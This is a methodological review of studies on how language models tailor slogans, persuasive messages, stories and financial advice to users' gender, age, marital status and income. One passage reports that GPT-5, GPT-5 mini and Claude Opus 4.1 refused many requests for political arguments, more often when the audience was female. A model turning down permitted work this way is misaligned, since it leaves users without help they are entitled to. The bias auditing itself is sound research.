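The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also poorly suited to rare words, which are often the interesting ones. If "beautiful" appeared in 15 of the 100 slogans for women and in none of the generic ones, the gap would be 0.15, too small for the test to detect. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for yes-or-no counts, would detect even a split of six to none.

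Yilmaz and Ashqar interpret steeper curves for younger people and for those with less education as a sign of more empowerment language. But a curve is steep where many slogans have similar counts, and those counts could all be low. They also use the charts to compare women with men, although the test compares each group's slogans with the generic ones for "any individual". Slogans for women could differ detectably from the generic ones, and slogans for men not, without any detectable difference between the slogans for women and men.

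### Where the table and the charts disagree

Both analyses count terms from the same lists in the same slogans, so they should agree about which groups get more of each theme. Of the conclusions in the text that are based on the charts, 18 can be compared with the table, and 10 of those conflict with it.

| List | Gender | Age | Marital status | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
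| Financial | Conflict | Conflict | Not discussed | Conflict | Conflict |
| Benefits and features | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| Demographic-specific | Not discussed | Agree | Agree | Conflict | Agree |

The table contradicts the conclusions drawn from the charts most clearly on the financial list. Yilmaz and Ashqar conclude from the charts that men get financial terms more often than women, and that high earners get them more often than low earners. In the table, women score four times as high as men, and the lowest earners score six times as high as the highest. The results for age and education are reversed in the same way.

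In the table, divorced people have the highest score of the three marital statuses on the benefits list, but the charts reportedly show them getting terms from it less often than married or single people. The charts also reportedly show no difference by income on this list, while the table shows a six-to-one ratio.

The charts and the table support opposite claims of harm. In their discussion, Yilmaz and Ashqar follow the charts and warn that people with low incomes may miss financial information that others receive, which would be a step towards an allocative harm. According to the table, low earners receive the most financial information, so the worry would be about the rich instead. Only a recount of the slogans could settle which is right, and the paper prints just one for each audience.

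Both analyses find more empowerment terms in slogans for women than in slogans for men, which is some reassurance that the difference is real. But both presumably use the same counts, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. It also doesn't show how large the difference is.

### What the word lists count

Even an accurate count would have limited value because the lists match the slogans poorly, as the 17 printed samples alone show.

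Together the samples contain 12 hits on the financial list. Eleven are the word "savings", and the other is "wealth", in the slogan for people earning over $250,000. But every prompt asked for a slogan for "a savings product", so "savings" mostly reflects the task. *AI for slogans?* (Kovács, 2026) reports the same pattern in 520 slogans that four language-model services wrote for environmentally friendly brands, in English and Hungarian, in 2022 and 2023. In English, prompt words such as "green", "local" and "sustainable" were among the most frequent on every service.

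The financial score may therefore depend largely on whether ChatGPT wrote "savings" or "save". The sample for people with PhDs begins "Saving Smarter, Investing Wiser", which names two financial activities, but it scores zero because neither "saving" nor "investing" is on the list. None of the samples mentions an interest rate or a fee, but the prompt didn't include any.

The benefits list has a similar weakness. Its only hits in the samples come from "secure", which appears in five of them. On the list, the word appears beside "safe" and "fraud prevention" and presumably refers to account safety. In "Secure your golden years", however, it is a verb meaning something like "obtain". All three age samples use it this way, so an age band could score high on benefits because of a stock opening rather than any benefit of the product.

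Some entries appear on more than one list:

- "support" counts as empowerment and as a benefit;
- "growth" and "ambitious" count as empowerment and as demographic-specific;
- "tailored", "customized" and "dynamic lifestyle" count as benefits and as demographic-specific.

A slogan that promises "growth" thus raises two scores, although in a savings advertisement the word usually refers to money. Some shorter entries also appear within longer ones, such as "wealth" in "grow your wealth", and Yilmaz and Ashqar do not explain whether such a phrase counts once or twice.

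The words missing from the lists are probably a worse problem. "Savings made easy, man-style!" has one hit, for "savings". Neither "man-style" nor "beautiful" is on any list, so the wording that makes these slogans worth discussing adds nothing to any score. The married slogan's "happily ever after" and the older people's "wise and experienced" are missing too. The generic "Save Smarter, Achieve More!" has a hit on the demographic-specific list because "achieve" is on it, so it counts as more specific to a group than the "man-style" slogan.

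The empowerment list is also narrow, since it includes "empowering" but not "power", "unlock" or "unleash". The sample for the lowest earners contains "Unlock the Power of Every Dollar" and scores zero for empowerment, while "Empowering women, one dollar at a time" scores one. Five of the 17 samples contain "unlock", all for income or education groups. A broader list might therefore shrink or reverse some of the differences, though 17 samples are far too few to tell.

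Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, re-examined Antoniak and Mimno's argument that word lists used to measure bias can carry biases of their own, so researchers should first check carefully why each word is there. The demographic-specific list here includes "luxury", "elite" and "prestige" for the rich but no equivalent words for people on low incomes, so it is better at detecting language aimed at the rich.

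### What survives, and what a repeat would need

The sample slogans are still useful because they show that a ChatGPT model wrote "man-style" when asked for a slogan for men and "beautiful" when asked for one for women. They can't be used to estimate how often it did so, because each is one of about 100 and Yilmaz and Ashqar do not explain how they chose it. The claim that slogans for women contain more empowerment terms is plausible and worth testing properly.

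As of December 2026, there is no sign of a journal version, correction or replication of Yilmaz and Ashqar's preprint. Its public record lists only the original version of 18 February 2025. The closest later study, Islam's *Who Gets Which Message?*, audited targeted messages from three named models but did not repeat the savings task.

The audit would be easy to repeat, since a model can write thousands of short slogans in an afternoon. A repeat should name the exact model and the date. Kovács gave ChatGPT the same three English prompts in December 2022 and July 2023 and got noticeably different slogans. The ratio of different words to total words rose from 0.40 to 0.61, and every slogan in the later set contained a colon. Both sets came from the free version, so the name of the service is not enough to identify what a researcher tested.

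The number of slogans also matters. Dividing the 5% risk of a false positive by 64 is a simple way to allow for 64 comparisons. With 100 slogans per group, this raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold from 0.19 to about 0.28, which only a very large difference would exceed. With 1,000 slogans per group, the threshold falls to about 0.09. Most readers would find it more useful to see the share of slogans with at least one empowerment term, for each group and for "any individual", with a margin of error.

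When choosing which words to count, the researcher could leave out any that appear in the prompt and have people check the lists before the count. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) offers a partial example. It used two language models to draft word lists for gender, age and religion, then had people validate the results. For gender, it also compared the drafts with an established list of 222 word sets. GPT-4.1's draft covered more than 79% of that list and Llama 3.3's less than 54%. For age, it found no existing list extensive enough for such a comparison, and the same is likely true of marital status and income.

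Lists drawn up in advance would still miss unexpected words like "man-style". Dividing the slogans at random into two halves would probably work better. The researcher could search the first half for any word that is more common for one audience than for the others, and test only those words on the second half. This would find "beautiful" if ChatGPT really favours it for women, and discard it if the pattern in the printed sample was a fluke.

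The original prompts contain little besides the audience, so the most informative change would be to give the model a fuller brief. Kovács also tried a prompt for an invented clothing brand that gave its name, material, style and price range as well as its target group, "green thinking young adults". Only 4 of the 60 slogans in that analysis mentioned the audience's age, while 32 mentioned fashion. The analysis used 2023 models, did not vary the audience, and counted only explicit mentions, so a slogan about "the future" could still have been written with young people in mind. Running the savings task with and without an interest rate, a fee and a minimum deposit could show how much of the difference between audiences remains when the model has something else to write about.

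## Messages that differ only in the audience named

The savings prompts in Yilmaz and Ashqar's audit differed only in the audience they named, so the audit's problems were in its word lists and arithmetic, not its basic design. Researchers call two requests that are identical except for the group named *paired prompts*. If the answers differ consistently, the group label must be the cause. Two experiments from 2026 apply this design to persuasive text, using named models and more elaborate measures. Both cover gender and one also covers age, but neither covers marital status or income.

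### Climate messages for men, women and four age groups

Islam, a computer scientist at Purdue University, published the smaller experiment in the Findings volume of the ACL 2026 conference. Islam asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large for short messages about energy. Some prompts specified a "pro-energy" stance, which favours oil, gas and coal, and others specified a "clean-energy" stance.

The first set of prompts specified only a gender, one of four age groups and a stance. There were 16 combinations, and three models each wrote one message per combination, for a total of 48. The second set added a US region and a theme, such as patriotism, the economy or human health. Its 440 combinations produced 1,320 messages.

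Every prompt named both a gender and an age group, so the experiment has no generic message for comparison. If the messages for men and women differ, the models may have changed their wording for women, for men or for both.

Islam measures word choice with an *odds ratio*. The odds of a word are the number of times it occurs divided by the number of times other words of the same kind occur. The ratio is the word's odds in messages aimed at men divided by its odds in messages aimed at women, so a value above 1 means the word is relatively more common in messages aimed at men. Islam adds 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero when a word never occurs.

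In the paper's invented example, the adjective "driven" appears 25 times among 500 adjectives in men's messages and 10 times among 600 in women's. The formula gives

(26 ÷ 476) ÷ (11 ÷ 591) = 0.0546 ÷ 0.0186 ≈ 2.93.

The paper prints 2.47, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the results, since the numbers are made up. Islam also takes the ratio to mean that "driven" is about 2.5 times as frequent for men, but an odds ratio only approximates a ratio of frequencies. The two are close for rare words (here the ratio of frequencies is 3) but not for common ones. If a theme accounted for 60% of the counted words in one set and 40% in the other, it would be 1.5 times as frequent, but the odds ratio would be 2.25.

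The first set had only eight messages per gender from each model, so Islam grouped words into nine categories instead of testing them individually. Agentic words, such as "confident" and "independent", leaned towards men in all three models, with odds ratios of 4.03 for GPT-4o, 1.44 for Llama and 4.20 for Mistral. Words about home and family leaned towards women, with ratios between 0.40 and 0.44. Communal words fit the stereotype only in Llama, where they leaned towards women (0.43). In GPT-4o and Mistral, they leaned slightly towards men.

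With so few messages, a few words can change the ratios a lot. If each gender's messages contained 20 listed words, three agentic words for men and none for women would give a ratio of 4.67. Islam reports no margins of error for these figures. Some of the lists also include words used to address the audience, counting "man", "guy" and "dude" as masculine and "lady", "woman" and "girl" as feminine. A message that opens with "Ladies" therefore looks more stereotyped than one that doesn't, even if the rest is identical.

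### Warmth for older readers

For age, Islam compares each group with the other three combined. In the main result, the models use words such as "caring" and "kind" more often for people aged 65 and over, with odds ratios of 6.27 for GPT-4o, 6.31 for Llama and 3.41 for Mistral. Islam connects this to the stereotype of older people as warm.

The full table does not support that reading well.

| Warmth, odds ratio | 18–24 | 25–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
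|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 4.50 | 12.12 | 6.27 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.79 | 4.35 | 10.47 | 6.31 |
| Mistral Large | 1.84 | 1.84 | 6.99 | 3.41 |

Warmth peaks at ages 45 to 64 in all three models, but no common stereotype holds that people of that age are especially warm. Messages to one group can contain more warm words than the rest only if messages to some other group contain fewer, yet every figure in the table is above 1. Adding 1 to each count can push every group's figure above 1 when a trait is rare, but not to the levels printed for GPT-4o and Llama. The published numbers were probably not calculated with the published formula.

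In the same table, GPT-4o uses competence words most for the over-65s (5.04, against about 2 for each younger group), the reverse of the stereotype. Islam also suggests that words for coldness, dependence and frailty tend to appear in messages to older readers. For GPT-4o, however, those three categories have the same four figures as incompetence and risk. Most likely, GPT-4o used no words from any of these five categories, and the figures reflect only the 1 that Islam added. Each figure is also based on four messages per age group from each model.

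The larger set of messages gives a more reliable result for age. Islam used a program to rate the formality of all 1,320 messages, and in each model the messages for people aged 18 to 24 were significantly less formal than those for every older group. A human copywriter would probably do the same, so the difference is better evidence of the models' sensitivity to the label than of prejudice.

### The Persuasion Bias Index

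For the larger set, Islam also built a score of how forceful a message is, the *Persuasion Bias Index*. It adds three parts:

- agency = (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) ÷ (all verbs of either kind);
- certainty = (certain words − hedging words) ÷ (all words of either kind);
- commands = 0.1 × the number of imperatives, such as "join" or "switch".

Agency and certainty each run from −1 to 1. A message with only low-agency verbs, only hedging words and two commands would score −1 − 1 + 0.2 = −1.8.

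The table gives the averages as women / men, with an asterisk where the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.42 / 0.60* | 0.66 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Certainty | −0.19 / −0.06* | −0.32 / −0.18* | −0.26 / −0.14* |
| Commands per message | 2.35 / 2.20 | 2.17 / 2.10 | 2.30 / 2.10* |
| Full index | 0.33 / 0.56* | −0.01 / 0.12* | 0.17 / 0.23 |

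Messages to men score higher on certainty in all three models. The full index, which also includes commands and agency, is significantly higher for men in GPT-4o and Llama but not in Mistral. All three models gave women slightly more commands, which is unexpected if the models are gentler with women. Agency differs significantly only in GPT-4o.

Llama's difference on the full index comes mainly from the certainty score. Only 70 of its 440 messages contained a verb that Islam's agency list could score, and the difference in certainty (0.14) is larger than the difference in the whole index (0.125). The interpretation of Llama's result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the certainty score measures certainty.

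A low score mostly doesn't mean that a message sounds timid. The hedging words in Islam's study include "can" as well as "might", "may", "could" and "perhaps". One of the study's lowest-scoring messages, at −1.8, says, "Together, we can power our homes and careers with sunshine and wind." That doesn't sound timid, but "can" counts as a hedge. The message also gets the lowest possible score on agency, even though it urges women in the Southeast to lead the nation in clean energy.

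Other examples show the same pattern. Islam prints ten messages with the lowest certainty score, and in each of them the only visible hedging word is "can". In the five with the highest score, the certain word is "will", often in a line saying that the reader's wallet or grandchildren will thank them. In these examples at least, the certainty score just reflects whether a message uses "will" or "can".

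The models may still treat men and women differently here. "You will save money" promises a result, while "together, we can" invites the reader to join in, which is closer to communal language. If Llama writes the first more often for men, that fits a familiar stereotype, though one more about cooperation than confidence. Islam could test this by recounting without "can" and reporting "together, we can" separately.

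A short message often contains only one word that counts toward its certainty score, which makes the score −1 or 1. A gap of 0.12 would result if the messages for women and men scored the same, except that 12 of every 100 messages for women had "can" as their only scored word where the men's messages had none. A statistical test detects this difference across 440 messages, but a person who read three or four would probably miss it.

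The index doesn't vary with age in the same way across models. GPT-4o scored 0.57 for people aged 45 to 64 and 0.34 for those over 65, whereas Mistral scored 0.10 and 0.32. These scores don't fit Islam's general conclusion that messages for older people are softer.

An emotion classifier gives the gender findings some support. Islam ran it on messages about two themes, future generations and support for climate policy, using 20 messages from each model for each gender and theme. Llama's messages about future generations had an average "caring" score of 0.31 for women and 0.15 for men. The classifier has 28 categories, so two themes and three models make 168 comparisons, of which about eight would be significant by chance. The paper lists 25 significant differences, and the score is higher for women in 21 of them. Chance would usually produce fewer, but the 28 scores for a message always add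 up to 1, so they are not independent. Several of the differences are also between very small scores, such as 0.002 and 0.001 for sadness.

### Whether added context amplifies stereotypes

Islam's most practical claim is that adding context to the prompt, such as a region and a theme, makes the stereotypes worse. If so, the usual advice to advertisers to write a fuller brief is bad. Kovács's clothing-brand slogans are weak evidence for the opposite, since few of them mentioned the audience's age when the brief had other details.

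The experiment can't settle this, because Islam measured different things in the two sets, which leaves no gender gap to compare across them. For the 48 short-prompt messages, Islam calculated odds ratios for categories of words but skipped style and persuasion, saying the sample was too small. For the 1,320 longer-prompt messages, Islam listed the individual nouns and adjectives most skewed towards each gender, and measured formality, emotion and persuasion. Islam tested for significance only in the larger set, so significant results appear only there. A sample 27 times as large would also reveal more differences even if context had no effect.

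The word lists from the larger set are also noisy. Llama's ten most male adjectives include "midwest" and "southeast", and its most female adjectives include "northeastern" and "southern", although the design gave both genders the same regions. GPT-4o's most female nouns include "turtle", presumably because one theme was animals.

Islam summarised the lists with the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures whether the men's words are closer to career words, and the women's to family words, in a numerical map of word meanings built from large amounts of text. The scores are in the stereotypical direction for all three models. But the women's nouns from Llama include "mother", "sister", "girl" and "lady", and the men's include "man", "guy" and "brother". Such maps already place female words nearer to family words, so greeting women as ladies and men as guys could produce a stereotypical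 score even if the rest of the message were identical.

A fair test of amplification would be easy to run. The researcher would generate equal numbers of messages with and without the region and theme, apply the same measure to both sets, and report the difference between the two gender gaps with a margin of error. It would also help to vary the kind of context, because a theme like "future generation" readily suggests grandchildren, while a price or a delivery date has nothing to do with who is reading. Themes like that may well widen the gaps and neutral details narrow them, but nobody seems to have checked.

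### Messages to a female or a male coworker

Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, ran a larger experiment with a measure that covers the whole message. They used GPT-4.1 to draft 150 requests for personal messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and 150 requests for political arguments, such as one for lowering the voting age to 16. They then wrote a female and a male version of each request. In the personal requests, they specified the recipient's gender, as in "my female coworker" or "my male coworker". In the political requests, they added "targeting a female audience" or "targeting a male audience".

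Thirteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Llama and Qwen, wrote answers of two or three sentences each. All date from August 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the models people use in late 2026. The researchers also gave each model a standing instruction that described it as a skilled rhetorician "who knows how to persuade different target groups". This encourages a model to tailor its text. Ordinary users give no such instruction, so the differences between messages to different audiences may be smaller in everyday use.

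Pauli and colleagues compared the two texts in each pair using a *model judge*, a language model that scores texts written by other models. The judge, GPT-4o, rated each pair on 19 categories, including agentic and communal language, appeals to logic and to emotion, and tones such as direct, polite, formal and affectionate. A score of 3 means the text shown first has much more of the quality, −3 means the second has much more, and 0 means they have it equally.

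Model judges sometimes favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers had every pair scored twice, in both orders. They subtracted the second score from the first and halved the result. Here is an invented example for communal language:

| Pair | Score with the woman's text first | Score with the woman's text second | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

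The category score is the average of the last column, about 0.67, so the women's texts are somewhat more communal. The *total gap* for a model is the sum of its category scores, ignoring their signs. If the only other categories were agentic, at −0.50, and formal, at 0.10, the total gap would be 0.67 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 1.27.

The total gap is useful for comparing models but hard to interpret by itself. It ignores the sign of each difference, so random differences add up instead of cancelling out, and even a model whose messages did not depend on gender would have a gap above zero. Several categories also overlap. A friendly line about spending time together could raise the scores for communal, relational, affectionate and emotional language, and so add to the total four times. Pauli and colleagues could have estimated the random part by sending the "female coworker" prompt twice and comparing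 the two answers.

### Communal for women, agentic for men

The differences ran in much the same direction in every model. Texts for women tended to be more communal, relational, affectionate and polite, and to appeal more to emotion, while texts for men tended to be more agentic, direct and task-focused, and to appeal more to logic. For personal messages, GPT-5 had a significantly larger total gap than the older GPT-4.1. A model's average answer length did not correlate significantly with its gap, although longer answers leave more room for differences.

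The differences between the messages are often mild. In a message asking a female friend to donate to charity, Llama 3.3 praised her "generosity and compassion"; the version for a male friend opened with "As someone I respect". The model used "bro" seven times, always for men. The word "wonderful" appeared 12 times for women and 3 times for men.

The political arguments differ more, in substance as well as tone. Arguing against a carbon tax, Llama wrote to women, "As a woman, you understand the importance of budgeting and making ends meet", and then discussed the cost of groceries for single mothers. Its argument for men covered job losses in male-dominated industries and incentives for green technology. Across all the arguments, "child" appeared 31 times for women and 4 times for men, while "innovation" appeared twice for women and 27 times for men. "Empower" appeared 35 times for women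 and 4 times for men. This is better evidence that models favour the word for women than the savings slogans provide, though it comes from a different model and task.

The two audiences received different reasons. A woman who reads only her version of the carbon-tax argument learns nothing about effects on industry, and a man who reads only his learns nothing about household bills. The 19 categories describe style, so they don't capture this difference. A study that listed and compared the reasons in each argument might find a more serious difference than any in tone.

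Part of the contrast in the arguments comes from the wording of the prompt. "Targeting a female audience" implies that gender is relevant to the task, and Llama responded by writing about women. A gendered word appeared in 98% of its arguments for women and 73% of those for men. In the personal messages, where "female" described a coworker or friend, the figures were 11% and 13%. The message results are more informative because the tone shifted even though the prompts gave little indication that gender mattered.

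Three models often refused to write the arguments. GPT-5 refused 84.7% of the requests that targeted a female audience and 69.3% of those that targeted a male one. The rates were 64.0% and 53.3% for GPT-5 mini, and 46.0% and 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.1. Pauli and colleagues left these models out of the argument results, which cover the remaining ten models.

With 150 requests of each kind, the difference for GPT-5 is 23 requests, which is unlikely to be chance. The difference for Claude is nine requests, which could easily be chance. The refusals probably reflect rules against political persuasion aimed at particular groups, but such rules should apply equally to messages aimed at men. A campaigner who gets fewer answers when writing for women has a quality-of-service complaint that is more concrete than most complaints about tone.

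GPT-5 mini also wrote the messages in 15 languages besides English, including Danish, Chinese, Turkish and Khmer. The differences went in broadly the same direction in every language, but their size varied. The gap in Chinese was significantly larger than in any other language except English. The size of the gap did not track a United Nations index of gender inequality in the countries where people speak these languages. The prompts stayed in English, so the test covers only the language of the answer. A request written entirely in Turkish, for example, might produce different results.

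### How far to trust a model judge

All of these category scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement. To check it, Pauli and colleagues had a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, score the same answers from Llama 3.3. They ranked the 19 categories from most female to most male according to each judge and compared the rankings with a Spearman correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.852 for messages and 0.814 for arguments.

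The word "woman" itself might lead a judge to rate a text as warmer than it is. To test this, the researchers replaced gendered words with neutral ones such as "human" and ran GPT-4o again. The correlations with the original results were 0.991 and 0.987. The correlation for messages is less informative than the one for arguments, since nearly nine in ten messages had no gendered words to replace. But even a neutral version of an argument about reproductive rights reveals its audience, so a judge biased toward rating women's texts as warm could still overrate its warmth.

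A high correlation between rankings also doesn't show how large the differences are. If Qwen had found every gap to be half as large as GPT-4o did, the correlation would still have been 1. The instructions encouraged the judge to find differences by telling it to avoid a score of 0 where possible and to choose a side if there was "any minor difference". Swapping the order of the texts changed the judgement in about a quarter of cases for messages and a fifth for arguments. Averaging the two orders corrects for a consistent preference for the first text, but it doesn't make an inconsistent judgement precise.

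The most useful check used human raters. Seven volunteers who did not know the hypothesis compared the 150 pairs of messages, and 11 paid workers in the UK and the US compared 140 pairs of arguments. Scoring 19 categories would have been too tiring, so the researchers asked only which text sounded warmer or more focused on togetherness, and which sounded more practical or direct. On average, the raters agreed with the judge, picking the texts aimed at women as warmer and those aimed at men as more practical significantly more often than the reverse.

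They agreed much less with each other about particular pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was low, ranging from 0.09 to a figure printed as 20.2, presumably a misprint of 0.202. The tilt is real across a hundred pairs, but in a single pair a reader often misses it or sees the opposite tilt. People who receive these messages see only one version, so they should find the difference even harder to notice.

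Together, the checks make it unlikely that the pattern is just an artifact of using GPT-4o as the judge. They don't cover the other 12 models, whose scores rest on the assumption that the judge is equally reliable for all of them. They also can't show which gender the models treat as the default, because the experiment left out the original requests, which named no gender until the researchers inserted "female" or "male". If messages to "my coworker" read like those to "my male coworker", the models would be treating men as the default and adjusting for women.

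The checks establish a difference in tone, which is not necessarily a harm. A woman whose friend praises her compassion is not obviously worse off than a man whose friend says he respects him. Pauli and colleagues suggest that such patterns could reinforce traditional gender roles, but they set aside whether anyone is harmed and which style persuades better. The literature they cite in support fits only loosely, because much of it, such as Robin Lakoff's work from the 1970s, is about how society teaches women to speak, whereas these messages are addressed to women. The messages seem to rest on the stereotype that a woman wants to be spoken to in the way women supposedly speak.

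### Age, marital status and income

The best later experiment on age does include a version that names no age. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 for 500-word stories about 22 everyday subjects, including debt, future savings and online banking. The prompts asked for a story "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" or "for a person". Each model answered every prompt three times, producing 594 stories in total.

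When prompted to write a story "for" someone, the models mostly wrote about that kind of person, so the results concern characters more than readers. When the prompt specified only "a person", the main character's median age was 30, far closer to the median of 23 in the "younger adult" stories than to the 72 in the "older adult" ones. Only 6% of the main characters in the "a person" stories were between 40 and 59. In stories about future savings, the median was 26.

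A generic message is therefore a doubtful baseline for age, as it may be for income. If a model writes its generic message about saving as if to someone in their twenties, a study that measured only how far each version differs from that message would find a large "bias" in the version for older people and almost none in the version for younger people.

The older characters also led narrower lives. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur. In the stories for older adults, younger people helped the main character about 55% of the time, and people of the same age did so 8% of the time. In one story, a smart refrigerator locks away an older person's food "for your protection". Older characters solved the central problem themselves in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The stories stereotyped older people more by presenting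 their competence as surprising, as in the sentence about Margaret that gives the paper its title, than by portraying them as helpless.

These figures also depend on a model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which estimated the characters' ages and decided who solved the problem. Sojib and colleagues did not check its coding against that of independent human coders. The age estimates are fairly reliable, because the median was also 30 in the stories that stated an age, but deciding who solved the problem takes more interpretation.

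For marital status and income, the closest experiments don't ask models for targeted messages. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) examined open-ended texts, such as to-do lists, for people with South Asian identities. Married people had the highest bias scores, often because of flattering associations. Single people commonly came second, with more negative associations. The study concluded that the models glorify marriage and stigmatise unmarried people, especially women. Because praise and stigma both raise the score, the score alone doesn't show which group was treated worse. The findings also may not apply to an English-language savings advertisement.

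On income, *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) tested whether models can imitate how people of lower and higher socioeconomic status write online. Naming the group in the prompt made the models' texts for the two groups differ more, often by more than the human texts did and sometimes in the wrong direction. For instance, people in the lower-status communities used more words that occur only once, but Mistral and Qwen used fewer for them when the prompt named the group. The models were writing as members of a group rather than for them, but a model that exaggerates how poorer people write may well exaggerate their reading preferences too.

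No later study seems to have put "married" and "divorced", or two income bands, into otherwise identical requests for persuasive messages. Cost can't be the reason, because Pauli and colleagues paid between $1.15 and $1.30 to have GPT-4o judge 150 pairs of messages in both orders, and their prompts would need only a different adjective for such a study.

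## Advice that changes with the user's gender, age, marital status or income

A chatbot's advice on what salary to request or how much of their savings to put into shares can cost users money, whereas a woman who receives a warmer message than a man may lose nothing. Several experiments keep a question of this kind fixed and change only who is asking or which client it describes. They test for allocative and quality-of-service harm more directly than the slogan and message studies do. Most of them vary gender. Only one seems to have tested how recent models treat marital status and income in advice, and it varies marital status together with having dependents.

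### The salary to ask for

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) ran three tests for bias on the same four models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B). The first used 100 questions from each of 18 subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. Before each question they gave the model an identity, such as "You are a female", and they compared the scores of 720 pairs of identities. Five pairs differed significantly. With a 5% false-positive rate, about 36 pairs could differ by chance, so five is no sign of bias. The test also measures how well a model answers when told it is a woman, which has little to do with how it treats women who use it.

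In the next test, a user described as male or female submitted an answer to an exam question and asked whether it was right. Most differences were again insignificant. In every significant one, the model accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong. A student who is told that her wrong answer is right gets worse tutoring, even though the model appears to favour her.

The clearest differences came from a question about pay. The user said, for example, "I am a female", mentioned applying for a job as a junior or senior specialist in Denver in 2024, and asked what salary to request as an opening offer. The model had to reply with only a dollar figure. Sorokovikova and colleagues covered five fields, including law and medicine, and asked each question 30 times. They varied the user's gender, ethnicity and migrant status (expatriate, migrant or refugee).

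The figures differed significantly in 111 of 400 pairs of identities, compared with about 20 expected by chance. In some cases, the models advised women to ask for substantially less than men. But only 40 of the 400 pairs compare a woman with a man, so most of the 111 differences concern ethnicity or migrant status. The charts show a significant gender difference in 4 of 10 jobs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1 of 10 for GPT-4o mini. They show a significant difference by migrant status in 9 of 10 jobs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and all 10 for GPT-4o mini.

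The most quoted result will probably be the comparison of a "male Asian expatriate" with a "female Hispanic refugee", in which the man received the higher figure in 35 of 40 cases. Sorokovikova and colleagues built these two identities from the labels with the highest and lowest averages in the earlier runs, so a large gap is unsurprising. The labels also carry information about work. "Expatriate" suggests a professional sent abroad by an employer, and "refugee" suggests someone who may lack local references.

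Like the savings prompts, this one tells the models little besides the user's identity, leaving out experience, qualifications and current pay. The models may have suggested lower figures for women because they drew on what women in these jobs earn, although the user asked what to request. If so, a woman who follows the advice may help keep her own pay low. The experiment didn't test whether anyone would follow it.

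### What women ask and what the label adds

Real users phrase their questions differently, and this may affect the advice more than any label. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for spending and investing advice. They sent these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated people who followed its advice every year from age 22. When the simulation used only women's requests, wealth at 60 was about $60,000, or 4.1%, lower than when it used only men's. The amounts saved were nearly the same, but wealth was lower because the advice in response to women's requests put 3.48 percentage points less in risky assets, mostly shares.

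Women used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan" more often, while men more often wrote "portfolio", "equity" and "crypto", according to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. To separate the effect of these differences from the effect of gender itself, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of requests that didn't mention the writer's gender. They added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each at random, so a request written by a man could carry either label. They then estimated

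share in risky assets = βD × (a woman wrote it) + βS × (it says "I am a woman") + an adjustment for age, income and employment + error.

βD measures what changes when a woman rather than a man writes the request, with the label held fixed. It came to −0.92 percentage points. βS measures what changes when only the label does, and came to −0.54. About a third of the gap in this set therefore comes from the model's response to the label, and the rest from what people asked.

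The label has a small effect. It would lower a recommended share of 60% in risky assets to about 59.5%. If wealth falls in proportion to that share, the label alone would account for roughly 0.6% of wealth at age 60, or about $9,000 of the $60,000. Choukhmane and colleagues think their estimate is probably too low, because the gender gap was much larger among requests whose writers had mentioned their own gender. But those writers may also have asked for different things, so the larger gap doesn't show that the label had a larger effect.

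Experience with using AI for financial advice mattered at least as much as gender. Requests from people who had never used it this way led to 5.7% less wealth at 60 than requests from people who had. If inexperienced users are more common in some groups than in others, those groups could get worse results even from a model that ignores group labels.

### Seven chatbots and one household

A more widely reported test, published in the *Journal of Financial Planning*, used fixed questions instead. Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) gave seven chatbots prompts about three household situations and varied the race or gender of the person described. According to Quartz, they used the free versions within one week in August 2025 and compared profiles of a white man, a white woman and an African American man.

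The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes three situations. In the first, a 30-year-old with a full-time job, an unemployed spouse, two children and a household income of $100,000 asked how much to keep for emergencies. In the second, the same kind of person had $300,000 to invest and wanted to take little risk. In the third, a retired 67-year-old with a retired spouse asked how much to withdraw each year.

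Recommended emergency savings ranged from $19,500 to $37,500, depending on the chatbot. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended more for the woman and the African American man than for the white man, while Claude recommended $37,500 for everyone. Chatterjee suggested that a model might associate a minority man with a longer search for work, which would be a reason to save more. A larger fund could be sensible for someone who does face a longer search, but it ties up money that could earn more elsewhere, and the prompt contained nothing about this person's job prospects.

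The investment answers differed more. DeepSeek put 75% of the African American man's portfolio into bonds, compared with 30% for the two white profiles. Meta AI instead recommended the most shares for the African American man and the most bonds for the white woman. The published accounts mention no repeated runs, and one answer per prompt from each chatbot could not show that race or gender caused these large differences. The next step should be to send DeepSeek each of the three prompts 50 times.

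The accounts also disagree about the chatbots' retirement advice. The university reports that all seven recommended withdrawing 4% a year for everyone. Quartz reports that two suggested 5% for some profiles, and the Star-Telegram reports that five recommended 4% and two recommended 5%. On $500,000 of savings, the difference is $5,000 a year.

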